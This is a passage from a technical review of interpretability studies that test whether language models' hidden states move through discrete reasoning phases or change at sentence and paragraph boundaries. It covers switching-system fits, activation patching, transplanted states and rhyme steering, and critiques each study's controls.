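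The algorithm computes the probabilities by going through the trace forwards and then backwards. Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, that a switch has a probability of 0.1, and that the model was calculating when the state was 0.1. The next value is 1.1. The expected value was 0.05 under calculating and 2.05 under checking, so 1.1 fits both about equally well. Because switches are rare, the probability that the regime has switched is only 14 per cent. The value after that is 2.5, which is very close to the value expected under checking, so the backward pass raises the probability of a switch at the earlier step to 60 per cent. The estimated regime at a position therefore depends on later states as well as earlier ones.

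### Four regimes in eight models

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted such a system to traces from eight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the final-layer state after each sentence, which gave about 9,800 traces with 40,000 transitions between sentences. They projected the states onto 40 principal components, which kept about half of the variance.

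A single linear rule for all transitions reached an $R^2$ of 0.51, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. Its errors seemed to form several clusters, and four was the best number by standard criteria. With four regimes, $R^2$ on new traces rose to 0.68.

The two figures come from models that differ in more than the number of regimes. In a separate comparison, Carson and Reisizadeh restricted a single rule to the same 40 directions as the switching model. The single rule reached an $R^2$ of 0.58 and the four regimes reached 0.74, so switching itself added about 0.16. When each regime could only shift the state by a fixed amount, regardless of the current state, $R^2$ fell to 0.35. Much of the predictability therefore comes from how the next state depends on the current one, not from knowing the regime.

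Before fitting, Carson and Reisizadeh removed transitions in which the state moved less than a set distance, to reduce "jitter". This matters because one would expect small movements between phases, or in a process without phases. If movements along one direction follow a normal distribution, dropping those shorter than one standard deviation leaves two separate groups, although the original distribution had a single peak. The effect is probably weaker when the states have many dimensions, but Carson and Reisizadeh do not report how many movements they removed or whether the clusters remain without the filter.

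Each trace also has only about four transitions, so a regime has little room to begin, last and end. Some regimes may only describe the move from the first sentence to the second, or from the last calculation to the answer. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the four regimes correspond to decomposing the problem, putting the answer together, exploring, and getting stuck in failure loops. These names are their interpretation, since they did not compare the regimes with labelled text.

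In a second experiment, Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B wrote traces of about 50 sentences on topics such as vaccination, and some of the traces contained misleading prompts at set points. As an independent measure, the researchers asked the model at each sentence whether the false claim was true. The answers tended to stay near "false" or jump to "true", with few in between. A system with three regimes predicted the final belief correctly in 88 per cent of cases for Llama and 85 per cent for Gemma, compared with 68 and 65 per cent for a recurrent network. The second experiment is better evidence of abrupt change than the main one, but the misleading prompts may have caused the jumps, so it doesn't show that a model switches between phases when it reasons without them.

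### What better prediction can show

Several linear rules can fit the data better than one even when nothing switches. Suppose the next state depends on the current one by the smooth curve $y = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best straight line explains none of the variance. Two lines, one for each half, explain 94 per cent, but the curve has no break at zero or anywhere else. A switching model can approximate any smooth, curved movement this way, with regimes that are just convenient pieces of the approximation.

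The regimes can also appear to predict more than they do if the algorithm chooses them after seeing the outcome. Suppose a coordinate moves by pure noise, and one regime predicts an average upward move while the other predicts an average downward move. If the algorithm assigns each step to whichever regime fits better, the two regimes explain 64 per cent of the variance, even though the movement is completely unpredictable. With 40 equally variable coordinates, a split along one of them would explain less than 2 per cent, so the problem is worse when the movement is concentrated in a few directions.

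Carson and Reisizadeh define their prediction using only the states up to the current one. But they compute the regime probabilities with the forward-backward algorithm, which normally also uses later states, including the one being predicted. A cleaner test would use only the forward pass and include a smooth nonlinear model for comparison. The belief experiment did include such a model, a recurrent network, and it did clearly worse than the switching model (an $R^2$ of 0.48 against 0.72 for Llama). That favours switching if the regime probabilities did not use later states.

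### Base models and reasoning models

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, asked whether training a model to reason changes its regimes. They compared four base models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with reasoning models built on them. The models solved problems from three mathematics collections and one collection of exam questions. The researchers split each trace into sentences at the punctuation and took the hidden state at the last token of each sentence.

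Harrasse and colleagues compressed the states with CEBRA, a method from neuroscience. It trains an encoder to give similar vectors to neighbouring sentences and different vectors to distant sentences or sentences from other problems, much like the loss that Bhalla and colleagues used for lasting features. This training could itself create the persistence they were looking for, so they trained a second encoder that matched random, non-neighbouring sentences from the same trace. For the base version of Qwen-14B on school mathematics, the average probability of staying in a regime fell from 0.74 to 0.50, so the first encoder had contributed much of the persistence. For the reasoning version, it fell only from 0.82 to 0.76. The reasoning models stayed more persistent than their base models in all 12 combinations of model and problem collection.

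In the main analysis, where the number of regimes was chosen separately for each case, persistence hardly differed in two of the four pairs. The table shows averages over the problem collections, with the base model first. The effective number of regimes gives less weight to rarely used regimes. The last column is calculated from the two columns after the model's name.

| Model pair | Persistence | Effective regimes | Transition structure | Persistence minus 1/regimes |
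|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.70, 0.82 | 4.6, 4.7 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.61 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.78, 0.79 | 2.6, 5.3 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.78, 0.77 | 3.0, 5.8 | 0.43, 0.58 | 0.45, 0.60 |
| Qwen-32B and QwQ | 0.74, 0.79 | 5.3, 5.6 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.61 |

Transition structure measures how far each row of $T$ is from giving every regime the same probability. It rose in all four pairs, and Harrasse and colleagues call this the most consistent evidence that training makes the transitions more differentiated. However, the last column gives nearly the same values. If the chance of leaving a regime is below $1/K$, the measure equals persistence minus $1/K$, no matter which regimes follow one another. It therefore rises when a model has more regimes or stays in them longer, and it gives almost no information about whether planning leads to calculating or calculating to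 checking.

Measured persistence depends on the number of regimes. Harrasse and colleagues prove that splitting one regime into identical copies can lower it without changing how well the system fits. If a regime has a 0.8 probability of continuing and the system picks one of two copies at random each time, the probability of staying in the same copy is only 0.4. Comparisons are easier to interpret when the number of regimes is fixed. Harrasse and colleagues used five regimes to compare two versions of each model on school mathematics problems that both versions had solved. The average stay in a regime rose from 2.2 to 4.7 sentences for Qwen-1.5B and from 2.9 to 8.7 for Qwen-14B.

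Correct answers therefore can't explain the difference, but the length of the traces might. A base model that solves a problem in five sentences can't stay in one regime for nine sentences. Reasoning models also tend to write more sentences about the same step, and the study did not match traces by length. When Harrasse and colleagues trained Llama-8B on 100,000 reasoning traces, the number of regimes rose over the course of training but persistence fell.

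### Shuffled sentences

As a further control, Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each trace without changing their vectors, then refitted the system. For the reasoning version of Qwen-14B on school mathematics, the average stay fell from 8.0 to 3.0 sentences. Before shuffling, the switching system predicted slightly better than a single linear rule, by 0.061 in $R^2$. After shuffling, it predicted worse by 0.349. The other models showed similar reversals.

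The regimes evidently depend on the order of the sentences, but a gradual drift would also pass this test, as it does in the search for change points. A state could move steadily along a curved path over 20 sentences, so that no single linear rule fits it well. A system that cuts this path into four equal pieces would switch regimes at three of the 19 transitions, which gives a persistence of 0.84. The regimes would also come in a fixed order, from the restated question to the final answer, even though the path has no phases.

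The predictive gains also fit poorly with the idea that reasoning training creates the regimes. In all six comparisons that Harrasse and colleagues list for school and competition mathematics, switching improved prediction more for the base model than for the reasoning model. For Llama-8B on competition problems, the gain was 0.116 for the base model and 0.042 for the reasoning model. The regimes therefore explain less of a reasoning model's movement, although it may stay longer in each one.

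To find out what the regimes meant, the researchers had a small language model assign every sentence to a stage such as planning, calculating or checking. In the reasoning version of Qwen-1.5B, one regime contained 78 per cent of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68 per cent of those that checked a result. Final answers mostly had a regime of their own, while planning and setting up the problem were spread over several. This is the study's most direct evidence for phases with a recognisable function. But the 78 per cent is weak evidence if that regime covers most of the trace anyway, and the regime for final answers could simply reflect their position at the end of the text. An overall score of agreement between regimes and stages would be more convincing if it were compared with the score predicted from sentence position alone.

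### Swapping labels and steering a model

Harrasse and colleagues describe two further tests as causal, but only one intervenes on a language model. In the state-swap test, they kept the fitted rules but randomly swapped them between regimes. Prediction became much worse in every model, which they take to mean that the regimes are functionally necessary. But this test changed only the statistical description of states the language model had already produced.

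Any set of regimes with different rules would pass this test, even if the regimes correspond to nothing in the process that produced the data. In the pure-noise example, the upward and downward regimes had an $R^2$ of 0.64. Swapping their labels makes the system predict a downward move whenever the state goes up, and $R^2$ drops to −1.9.

Transplanting a reasoning model's rules into the corresponding base model does change the base model's behaviour. Every 20 tokens, the software finds the reasoning model's regime nearest to the base model's hidden state and looks up the most likely next regime. It then uses the reasoning model's rules to work out which way the state should move, and adds a vector in that direction to the residual stream. Harrasse and colleagues tried this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Given eight new attempts with steering, Qwen-1.5B solved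 60 per cent of the 50 school mathematics problems at least once, and Llama-8B solved 46 per cent of 30. On the other collections, the models solved between 22 and 33 per cent.

The baseline is zero because the experiment included only problems that the base model had failed eight times in a row. If the model solves a problem once in ten attempts on average, it has a 43 per cent chance of failing all eight attempts, and then a 57 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in eight more without any steering. To show how much the regimes contributed, the experiment needed eight new attempts by the unsteered model and another eight with a random steering vector of the same length.

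The steering also mostly pushes the model to stay in its current regime, because with a persistence around 0.8, the most likely next regime is usually the current one. The software adds the steering vector at layer 27 of Qwen-1.5B and layer 31 of Llama-8B, the last layer of each model. No later layer can carry the change to other positions, so each addition affects only the choice of the next token, and this happens once every 20 tokens. Changing a few tokens can change the course of a solution, as the resampling experiments showed, but this would not establish that the model reasons in regimes.

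Harrasse and colleagues also used the regimes to choose among unfinished traces. Their method was more accurate than a vote among complete answers in 11 of 12 settings, by 4.5 percentage points on average. It combines the regimes with several other scores and generates extra attempts from the trace it keeps, so the gain can't be credited to the regimes alone.

### No phases in 997 traces

Gupta and Kumar, in *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared inferred regimes with phase labels and found practically no agreement. They applied switching systems to layer 16 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B while it worked on 997 competition mathematics problems. Their score was normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing the regime $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about the phase $P$. One common version is

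$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(Z;P)}{H(Z)+H(P)}$$

where $I$ is the information the two share and $H$ is the uncertainty in each. A score of 1 means that regimes and phases match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Gupta and Kumar never found a score above 0.005, whatever settings they used. With two equally common phases and two regimes, this would correspond to guessing the phase correctly 54 per cent of the time instead of 50.

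The regimes did correspond to position in the trace and, less strongly, to token type. At phase boundaries, the hidden states shifted by only 0.29 standard deviations along the second principal component. Two normal distributions that far apart overlap by 88 per cent.

Gupta and Kumar conclude that reasoning is a continuous process, which goes further than their evidence. They also found that the directions in which the states vary most are unrelated to those that best distinguish the phases. Principal component analysis would therefore discard most of the phase information before the switching system could use it. This explains why the system failed, but it also makes the failure weak evidence about the uncompressed hidden state. Even a perfect method would score badly if the labels were unreliable, or if the model had discrete phases that did not match the labels.

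### Why the results differ

The choice of model and problems can't explain the disagreement. One of the reasoning models that Harrasse and colleagues studied is the same distilled Llama-8B, and they too used competition mathematics. The tests were different, though:

| Study | How the researchers judged the regimes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carson and Reisizadeh | Prediction of the next sentence's state | Better with four regimes than with one |
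| Harrasse and colleagues | Prediction, persistence, share of each labelled stage | Small gain in prediction, partial match with stages |
| Gupta and Kumar | Overall agreement with phase labels | Almost none |

The first and last results are compatible because a system can predict the next state well using regimes that a reader can't interpret. However, Harrasse and colleagues found a partial match with stages, which conflicts with the near-zero agreement that Gupta and Kumar found.

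The sampling unit probably accounts for some of the difference between the studies. Gupta and Kumar's regimes follow token type, which suggests that they sampled the states at many kinds of token. The other two studies used only sentence ends. The current token strongly affects the hidden state, so a system fitted to every token may well find one regime for numbers and another for punctuation. Sampling only at sentence ends removes most of this variation.

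The compression method also affects the regimes. When Harrasse and colleagues replaced their encoder with principal component analysis, the system used more regimes and switched between them more often. Their encoder favours features that neighbouring sentences share, which include position in the trace and may include the current activity. The regimes found with this encoder could therefore be real phases, pieces of a gradual movement from question to answer, or a mixture of both.

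On balance, the evidence fits gradual movement at least as well as discrete phases. Checking and expressing uncertainty are the best candidates for a distinct phase, because they can occur mid-trace and recur, so position alone would not easily identify them. To show that checking, for example, is a distinct phase, a study would need to compare labelled checking sentences with labelled calculations from the same part of the trace and find a sharp change in the hidden state between them.

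### When the text sets the units

A study that takes one hidden state per sentence also can't locate a change within a sentence, because every change point falls at a sentence boundary by construction. If a model's reasoning moved from calculation to doubt in the middle of a sentence, the change would appear at the end of it. Such a study can be used to compare sentences, but not as evidence that the hidden state changes at sentence ends.

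Carson and Reisizadeh justify their choice by showing that the state moves much farther between sentence ends than between neighbouring tokens. But sentence ends are also many tokens apart, so the relevant comparison would be with pairs of mid-sentence tokens equally far apart.

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, used units even more visible in the text. They instructed three versions of Llama-3.1-8B to begin each step of a solution with "Step" and a number, and recorded the hidden state at the token just before each marker. They trained a probe for each step number to distinguish its states from all the others. The Step 1 probe was over 99 per cent accurate at every layer. The Step 5 probe was between 58 and 77 per cent accurate at the lowest layer and exceeded 90 per cent only after layer 6. The base model already showed this pattern, and probes trained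 on one version mostly worked on the others.

Sun and colleagues conclude that each step has its own region in the space of hidden states and that the model tracks its progress through the solution. The result for Step 1 is trivial because the state before it always follows the same prompt ending, "Solution:". Before each later step, the model is about to write the step's number, so its hidden state can be expected to encode the count whether or not its way of reasoning has changed. Position in the text could also separate the steps, since the fifth comes later than the second.

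To rule out an effect of the format, Sun and colleagues removed the instruction. The model still wrote "Step" in 64.5 per cent of its answers. In the others, they took the states at paragraph breaks, list items or sentence ends, and the original probes reached between 84 and 92 per cent accuracy at their best layers. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 59 per cent, but that control is too easy to beat. The training gave equal weight to "yes" and "no", although the correct answer is "no" for most states because they belong to other steps. If the five steps and the final answer were equally common, a probe that always answered "no" would be right 83 per cent of the time. Unless the reported accuracies correct for this imbalance, they are weak evidence that the model tracks its progress without numbered steps.

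*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) builds on the same markers and assigns every step to the nearest of a fixed number of "relative phases". A short solution skips some phases, and a long one has several steps in the same phase. This makes solutions of different lengths comparable, as intended, but a phase here is defined as a position in the solution.

Sun and colleagues also computed the average difference between the states before the steps and the state before the final answer, then added it to or subtracted it from the hidden state at the end of a solution. Adding it made the solutions shorter, and subtracting it made them longer. The length changed fairly steadily with the strength of the intervention until the model began to repeat itself. This looks more like gradual movement than a switch between working and finishing, but the lengths are averages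 over many problems, and an average can change smoothly even if each solution switches abruptly at its own threshold.

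## Testing boundaries by transplanting and patching hidden states

Most evidence on boundaries comes from reading hidden states without changing them. Experiments that replace the state at a boundary have mostly used boundaries visible in the text, such as line breaks, paragraph breaks and full stops.

### What patching adds to a probe

Activation patching uses two runs of a model, a source and a target. The software saves the hidden state at one position and layer of the source run, writes it over the corresponding state in the target run, and lets the model compute everything after that as usual:

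$$h_{j,\text{target}}^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_{j,\text{source}}^{(\ell)}$$

If patching shifts the output towards that of the source run, the replaced state can influence the output. Patching is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists other replacements, such as a vector of zeros, an average over many texts, or a state from a noisy version of the input.

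The patch reaches later positions only through attention. If the attention weights stay the same, it changes what a head in the next layer adds at a later position $t$ by

$$\alpha_{tj}\, W \big(h_{j,\text{source}}^{(\ell)} - h_{j,\text{target}}^{(\ell)}\big)$$

When the attention weights from later tokens to position $j$ are close to zero, the patch has almost no effect, however different the two states are. A patch after layer 20 also cannot affect the heads in layers 1 to 20, which have already used the original state. Researchers therefore often repeat a patch at every layer, or replace the states of all layers at once.

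A probe reads the state directly, so its success doesn't depend on these weights. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that probing reveals what information is present, while patching can show whether the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

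Hanna and Ameisen also ran a less artificial test, in which they gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe at the last token of the request predicted which of the four most common animals would appear, with an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. They then replaced that token's states at all layers with those from a request that had led to a different animal. In all six models they patched, the animal from the other request appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts, and the original animal stayed in more than 70 per cent. The models could presumably still get the original animal from the rest of the request.

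A failed patch doesn't show that the state contains nothing relevant, since a model may store the same information in several places. A successful patch shows that later tokens can use the inserted information, but they may not normally depend on the patched position.

### Moving a paragraph break into an empty context

Researchers can test what a single state contains by removing all the other text. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) had Gemma-2-9B write 1,000 texts with two paragraphs on different topics, 50 for each of 20 pairs of topics. They saved the states at the double newline between the paragraphs. They then gave the model a prompt containing only a start marker and a double newline, inserted the saved states at that newline in every layer, and let the model write.

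The transplant includes the final-layer state, so it passes on at least the likely first word of the paragraph. To allow for this, Pochinkov and colleagues also gave the model the first one or two words of the original paragraph without a transplant. They compared each result with the original by the cosine distance between text vectors from a separate encoder:

| What the model received | Mean distance to the original paragraph |
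|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.973 |
| Empty prompt and one word | 0.616 |
| Empty prompt and two words | 0.303 |
| Transplanted states | 0.214 |

The transplant did somewhat better than two words, but two words can nearly name a simple topic. In informal trials with more complex topics, the transplanted states captured only part of the topic. When the topic was recent findings in astrophysics, one transplant led to a paragraph about recent advances in artificial intelligence.

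In *PARASCOPES*, their 2025 follow-up, Pochinkov and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and far more varied texts. They compared the transplant with a second method, a linear map from the states at the paragraph break to a vector that a separate decoder turns back into text. They trained this map on 100,000 paragraphs, whereas the transplant needs no training. The average similarities to the original paragraph were:

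| Source of the new paragraph | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Transplanted states | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the original | 0.50 |
| Trained linear map | 0.55 |
| Full original context, written again | 0.82 |

GPT-4o-mini also rated the paragraphs. The subject was at least related to the original's in 76 per cent of the trained map's paragraphs and 43 per cent of the transplant's. But only 3 per cent of the map's paragraphs shared supporting details with the original, compared with 15 per cent of the transplant's. In one example, where the original paragraph was about migraine triggers, the map produced a vague paragraph on migraine symptoms and the transplant produced a fluent one on sleep. The map may do better on subjects partly because it has learned what paragraphs in this collection tend to be about, so its score is weaker evidence about what the model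 itself can use.

Pochinkov and colleagues also trained a map to predict an outline of the whole answer from the hidden state at the newline after the request. The predicted subject matched the answer's at least loosely in 61 per cent of cases, but only 24 per cent of the predicted outlines shared even basic details with the answer. The requests had listed the topics to cover, so the subject match is little evidence of planning.

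### Before, at and after the break

The transplant can also use the states of other tokens. Llama 3 merges a full stop and a following double newline into one token, so Pochinkov and colleagues returned to Gemma-2-9B, which separates them. For 20 pairs of topics, they transplanted the states of each token within ten positions of the paragraph break. They generated 64 texts from each token's states and compared them with the original paragraphs. The table shows the results for one pair, blockchain followed by Mayan architecture, and the average for all pairs.

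| Token transplanted | Similarity to blockchain | Similarity to architecture | Similarity to second topic, 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 0.45–0.55 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.12 |
| Double newline | 0.20–0.30 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.48 |
| After the break | 0.10–0.20 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.65 |

Pochinkov and colleagues see this as moderate evidence that the model prepares a paragraph only when it reaches the newline. The rise from 0.12 to 0.48 is large compared with the standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.15. The further rise to 0.65 isn't evidence of planning, because the model computes those states after the new paragraph has begun, with its first words as input.

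The low value before the break is harder to interpret. A state from the middle of a sentence leads the model to finish that sentence, and probably the rest of the first paragraph. If the state also contained information about architecture, the new text might end before that information had any visible effect. The test therefore shows which topic a state makes the model write about next, but could miss a topic the model would reach later.

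The request also named both topics, so information about the second topic was available at every token of the answer. The jump at the newline therefore shows when this information starts to dominate the state, not when the model chose the topic. A more informative test would request a paragraph about blockchain followed by one on any other subject. If transplants from the newline repeatedly led to the subject the model had originally written about next, the state would contain a choice that the request had left open. The topic should also vary when the model generates the second paragraph again from the same request, since otherwise the request could still have determined it.

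Pochinkov and colleagues tested whether the newline itself triggers the preparation by replacing other tokens near the break with double newlines and transplanting the resulting states. A double newline inserted five tokens before the real break gave a similarity to the second paragraph of 0.45, far above the 0.12 they had found for ordinary tokens before the break. This suggests that a newline can make the model gather information about the next topic early. A double newline inserted five tokens after the break gave a similarity of only 0.31, perhaps because it seemed to end the second paragraph.

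They conclude that a newline has this effect in some cases but not generally, and the results varied a lot between tokens. The two experiments also don't quite agree. Replacing the original newline with a newline changes nothing, so the two similarity scores should match, but the score was 0.62 in this test and 0.48 in the main one. Inserting a full stop or a comma at the same positions would help show how much of the effect is specific to paragraph breaks.

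Pochinkov and colleagues also tested which layers influence the topic of the next passage. Gemma-2-9B wrote about cleaning a house and then about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. The researchers combined the lower layers of one newline state with the upper layers of the other, and gradually raised the layer at which the two were joined. The first 25 of 42 layers had little influence on the topic. Layers 25 to 35 had the most, and the final layer had a further, smaller effect, which the researchers attribute to its control over the next word. The test used only one pair of topics, and the analysis used the best match among many generated texts, so it shows what the states can produce rather than what they typically produce.

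A model with an empty context can use only the transplanted states, whereas in the original text it could also use the request and the first paragraph. Testing whether the newline state is necessary there requires replacing only that state and leaving the rest of the context in place.

### A line break that only one model uses

Ma and Rui patched hidden states in an experiment on rhyming couplets. The first lines in each pair differed only in the last word, such as "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. For each pair, they patched one layer at a time, at either the last word or the newline, and generated 20 versions of the second line. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline.

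In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers, but its effect fell sharply around layer 30 of 62. The effect of patching the newline rose over the same layers and peaked at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Up to about layer 30, the attention heads that copy the rhyme to the newline have not yet attended to the last word, so replacing its state changes what they copy. In later layers, the newline already holds the rhyme, and later tokens take it from there. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word worked at every layer, while patching the newline did not work at any layer.

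The separate layers might each have too little effect, so Ma and Rui also replaced all layers at once. These are the percentages of second lines that took the new rhyme:

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

After the newline patch, Gemma-3-27B usually rhymed with a word that was not in its text, which is strong evidence that it can take the rhyme from the newline's state. The results for the last word are less remarkable because the two first lines differ only in that word, so replacing its state in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word itself. Ma and Rui list successful examples for five pairs, and in four of them the patch was at layer 0, 1 or 2.

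They then looked for the attention heads that copy the rhyme to the newline. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how much of the newline's attention went to the last word. In the top three heads, this share was 95 to 99 per cent, but replacing the outputs of all three together had almost no effect. When they replaced the outputs of the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, 46 per cent of the second lines took the new rhyme.

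Replacing a head's output with one from another run also brings in anything else the head read in that run. To isolate the path from the last word, Ma and Rui first patched only the last word and saved the five heads' outputs at the newline. In a second pass, they inserted these outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. The rhyme switched in 57 per cent of cases, which is 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole newline state at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads, or heads that attend to the comma, had no effect. However, the 90 per cent figure is a ratio of two uncertain rates from five pairs of prompts, and its confidence interval extends beyond 100 per cent.

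Inserting a vector of zeros, or a state from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the new rhyme. Ma and Rui ran these two controls at the last word, so the results don't directly cover the newline. They also acknowledge that the newline state may affect the rhyme only when someone replaces it with a different one. Switching off the five heads in an ordinary run would test this. If the model still rhymed as well as before, it could use the copy at the newline to rhyme but wouldn't need it.

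### Steering towards a rhyme or a word

A steering vector changes a hidden state less drastically than a patch, because it adds a direction and leaves the rest of the state in place. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors for ten groups of rhyming words by averaging the difference in hidden states between first lines with different rhymes. They added each vector at a single token in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in nearly all the models, often about as reliably as they rhymed without steering. Steering at the newline worked in only some models.

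Ma and Rui repeated their comparison with steering vectors and got the same result as with patching about which models use the newline. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the newline produced the intended rhyme in 85 to 95 per cent of cases between layers 30 and 40. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had practically no effect. The steering test covered ten rhymes, while the patching test used five pairs of prompts.

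Maar and colleagues also tested whether the model prepares the rest of the line for the rhyme, which changing the rhyme doesn't show. They removed the couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then let the model complete what remained. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that the models choose earlier words to lead up to the rhyme. The subject of the couplet could explain part of this, though. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, and a second line about darkness may suggest "light" even if the model never prepared a rhyme.

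Hanna and Ameisen reached a more sceptical conclusion about five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, networks that re-create part of a layer's computation from a small number of features. At the end of a couplet's first line, they suppressed the features for that line's rhyme and amplified those for a different rhyme. The larger models then used the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of couplets, while the best of them rhymed in about 60 per cent without any intervention.

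To see whether the earlier words had adapted to the new rhyme, they compared the original second line with the one written under steering, both without the last word. Models steered towards the new rhyme produced it about equally often after either line. If the earlier words of the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the models should have produced it more often after that line. The models seem to have carried the rhyme forward without adapting the earlier words much. This comparison is fairer than the one by Maar and colleagues, because both lines continue the same first line.

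Preparation over shorter distances was easier to find. In a few couplets, features for a particular word became active in Qwen3-14B before it wrote that word. Hanna and Ameisen amplified these features while the models continued the openings of simple stories. Steering towards "night" could produce "in the night", and steering towards "dream" could produce "a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10 per cent of the outputs contained the word, had suitable words leading up to it and stayed coherent.

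In the same study, Hanna and Ameisen also intervened on the boundary itself by changing features that are active just before a newline. Amplifying these features near the start of the second line made the models end that line early, and reversing them at the end of a finished couplet made the models keep writing. Because the features are active before the newline, they can cause the break.

They also affect text after the break. Reversing them at the end of the first line made most models fail to rhyme in more than 80 per cent of couplets, all selected from those the models had previously rhymed. Towards the end of the second line, models normally attend to the end of the first to retrieve the rhyme, and the features apparently help mark that position. A boundary state can therefore affect later text by helping the model locate information, even if the state doesn't contain a plan.

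### Full stops and question marks

Rhymes are a special case because the form makes the end of a line important. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) intervened on ordinary punctuation in short logic problems. They trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer true, false or unknown. In a typical problem, Harry is tall, tall people are round, and the question is whether Harry is round.

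They then set the punctuation marks' states to zero at one layer and measured how many answers remained correct. For the reverse test, they kept only the punctuation states and set all others to zero. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

In the last five layers of GPT-2, the question mark's state alone was enough for a correct answer. But the question mark comes at the end of the problem, where the model has to produce its answer, so the relevant information has to reach that position whatever token is there. Putting another word after the question mark would separate the effect of the punctuation from that of the final position.

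The results for full stops are more relevant to sentence boundaries. In GPT-2, full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the state at the first full stop with one from another problem, then asked about a fact that appeared only in that other problem. DeepSeek's answers matched the inserted fact in about 20 per cent of cases for most layers, but in about 60 per cent for layer 4. GPT-2's rate also peaked at layer 4, while the replacement had little effect in Gemma.

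Replacing the words of the first sentence but not its full stop worked in the early layers and lost most of its effect by layer 4 in GPT-2 and DeepSeek. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the models move information from the sentence to its full stop in these layers. The timing supports this and resembles the handoff in Gemma-3-27B. But there are only three possible answers, so some of the matches will be accidental, and a peak at a single layer of DeepSeek needs to be confirmed with other problems.

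Setting states to zero can also disturb a model for reasons largely unrelated to missing information. At layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when the researchers kept only the question mark's state, but it fell as they restored the states of more of the other words and left those of the full stops at zero. Because the restored states added information, the drop suggests that mixing zeros with ordinary states was itself a problem. States from another text are usually a better replacement because they are more likely to resemble those that occur in normal use.

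A more selective patch would change only part of the information in the hidden state at a full stop. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes such a method for lists of five words and for simple sentences. The method fits a model of how the state at the full stop encodes the preceding words, then changes the encoding of a single word, or of one subject or object. This could change the topic at a boundary without changing sentence length or grammar.

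### A full test of a detected change point

All these experiments chose their positions from the text. Testing a detected change point requires choosing the position from the hidden states alone, with the detector's settings fixed in advance. The patch then has to have a larger effect there than at comparable positions where the detector found nothing. Because detected changes often coincide with punctuation, the test needs four kinds of position:

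| | Change point | No change point |
|---|---|---|
| Text boundary | A double newline where the state shifts | A double newline where it doesn't, such as one in a list on a single subject |
| Inside a sentence | An ordinary word where the state shifts | The same word elsewhere, without a shift |

If patching has the same effect at newlines with and without a detected change point, the punctuation explains the effect and the change point adds nothing. Change points inside sentences matter most for the detector's usefulness, because a search for newlines would miss them. The control positions should also be about as far into the text as the change points and have similar surprisal.

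For the honeybee text, the source could be a run with the same first paragraph whose second paragraph is about honey. After each patch, the model writes many continuations. Let $q_t$ be the share of them that are about honey after a patch at position $t$, and $q_0$ the share without a patch. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{change points}}(q_t - q_0) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{controls}}(q_t - q_0)$$

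A positive $\Delta$ would mean that patches at change points have a larger effect than patches at the matched controls. Both runs should use the same request, and it should leave the second topic open, since otherwise the model could get the topic from the request.

A patch in the upper layers can change the next word directly, and that word can affect the rest of the text. To prevent this, one can force the same next few tokens in all conditions and score only what comes after them. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) uses a similar precaution to measure how much an inserted change of subject alters a model's states. It compares the 64 tokens before the insertion with the 64 after it, skipping the inserted text, and subtracts the same measure taken at random positions. Random positions are a useful minimum control, but most fall inside sentences, so controls with matching punctuation are still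 needed.

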